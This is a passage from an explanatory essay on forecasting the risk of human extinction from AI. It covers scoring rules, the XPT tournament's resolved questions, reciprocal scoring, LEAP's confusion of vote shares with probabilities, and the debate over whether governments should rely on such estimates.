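These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event that rare, about 1,000 would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable.

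Their conclusion still holds for extinction. Showing that a forecaster who never goes below 0.01% overestimates rarer events would take about 100,000 questions on such events, and a good record on rare bank failures wouldn't prove much about the forecaster's accuracy on AI. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

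### The mathematics Olympiad and other surprises

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by then. AI had progressed faster than either experts or superforecasters had expected. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

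| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the results were independent. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one result would.

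The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

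Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always forecasts no change would give extinction a probability of zero, and would keep an excellent record on that question as long as extinction didn't happen.

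The misses on AI do not by themselves show that the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is too low. They are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but they are weak evidence about whether people could control it. The sceptics in the institute's later project, most of them superforecasters, already gave AI a 90% chance of exceeding human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. If the risk from such AI stayed the same, raising that to 100% would raise their estimate of extinction by only a ninth. Earlier arrival could matter more, because it would leave less time for safety research and more dangerous years before 2100. But the Olympiad result alone is far from enough to justify the experts' estimate, which was eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

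The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its distant questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. The organisers can pay the prizes within days, even if the question is about 2100.

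Karger and colleagues explain why people would bother to think by imagining Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The three win a prize only if they all give the same number. Each could say 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling, and any of these would win if all three chose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, their best strategy is to do it too.

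More generally, a forecaster may care about being close to the truth, θ, and about being close to the average of the other forecasts, f̄. If α and π are the weights on these two aims, the best report is

f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(f̄)] / (α + π),

where E means the forecaster's best guess. If everyone's information is unbiased, the best guess of what others will say is the same as the best guess of the truth, and the forecaster simply reports it.

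Reciprocal scores don't reveal the error when everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, because both guesses shift together. Suppose the true risk is 5% but everything the forecasters have read suggests 0.1%. They could still predict one another almost perfectly and win prizes. In the Olympiad case, anyone who guessed in 2022 that superforecasters would give AI about a 2% chance of gold by 2025 would have earned a nearly perfect reciprocal score, even though 2% was a poor forecast.

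Karger and colleagues consider what happens when one person knows something that others have missed. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that people miss things independently, which is usually untrue of people who read the same sources.

The method did well in an experiment with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices, for the end of June 2021. One random group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

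That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the people who had to match their forecasts were indirectly trying to predict those outcomes too. No forecast for 2100 in the XPT was tied to real outcomes in this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if the tournament were repeated, forecasters could start from the published XPT medians and adjust them slightly, expecting others to do the same. The estimates might then converge without any new evidence. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues themselves call such scores a "silver standard" and recommend treating them warily.

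### LEAP's 23%

Some forecasts are hard to score even when the date arrives, because people disagree about what happened. LEAP lets its own panel decide, so its 2025 question on the pace of AI progress asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The institute initially reported the 23% figure as a probability.

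The original version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* contained the same mistake. Bouchard criticised the choice of scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (14 November 2025). Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and respondents had no option for less progress than that. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the paper, agreed to specify that the scenarios were only "best matches" but defended presenting the answers as probabilities, saying that asking about the panel's verdict let the institute reward accuracy.

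On 20 November Bouchard added that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. By 2 December the institute had corrected the paper.

A share and a probability can differ greatly. The table shows three hypothetical forecasters who all expect an average share of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Forecaster's probability of rapid progress |
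|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |

The panel may well be divided in 2030. Murphy said that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025, while Bouchard thought it described something close to human-level AI. The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. The forecaster in the second row should answer 23% if the penalty is the squared error, but 10% if it is the absolute error.

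The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this confusion in its 2026 question on whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was an 80% probability that they would agree, which is different from the probability that AGI exists. The XPT similarly asked whether one judge, Nick Bostrom, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. No panel could meet after human extinction, so this method can only help with smaller disasters and warning signs.

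### Should governments use these estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, as car insurers do; with a reliable theory, as for asteroids; or with a record of good judgement. Forecasters of AI extinction have none of these. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction from AI at least a 12% chance, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it less than 0.12%. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they could accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a guess is enough.

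Their objection is limited to extinction risk and public policy. They think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and Narayanan later co-authored LEAP's founding paper. In September 2026 Shendruk repeated their argument for a wider audience, adding that a number produced by combining many baseless ones is also baseless.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. Another reason they give is that the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters should report the high end of their range. This overstates the effect, because forecasters get their best expected score under a proper rule by reporting the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If someone's uncertainty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in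 a million to 1%, the mean is 0.11%, which is 11 times the logarithmic midpoint of 0.01% but only a ninth of the top.

Defenders of forecasting reply that policymakers rely on guesses anyway. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from. Molly Hickman, who has worked for the Forecasting Research Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus, makes a similar point in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, which is also a claim about probabilities.

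A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose a safety rule costs as much as saving 1,000 lives by other means, and would cut the chance of an AI disaster that kills 800 million people by a tenth. It is worth the cost if

0.1 × p × 800,000,000 > 1,000,

which means that p, the chance of the disaster without the rule, must be above 1 in 80,000. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if p were lower, whether or not anyone writes down a number.

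Writing the numbers down also makes it easier to find contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. Hickman imagines someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and a hugely disruptive AI cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the first number to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk makes the overall risk at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the person's estimate.

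But the reply doesn't show that published estimates are more accurate than a minister's private guess. Hickman's best example of forecasting is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, two weeks before it happened. They were forecasting a near-term event and had plenty of news to learn from, but forecasters of extinction have no comparable evidence. Karger accepts that officials find it hard to act on a "black box number" and would rather hear analysts explain what might happen and why.

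Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown these estimates to be accurate, but leaving them out of the discussion would only hide the assumptions behind a decision. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report serious accidents could plausibly meet both conditions. It would be hard to justify a ban on advanced AI if the risk were one in a million, or doing nothing if it were 5%.
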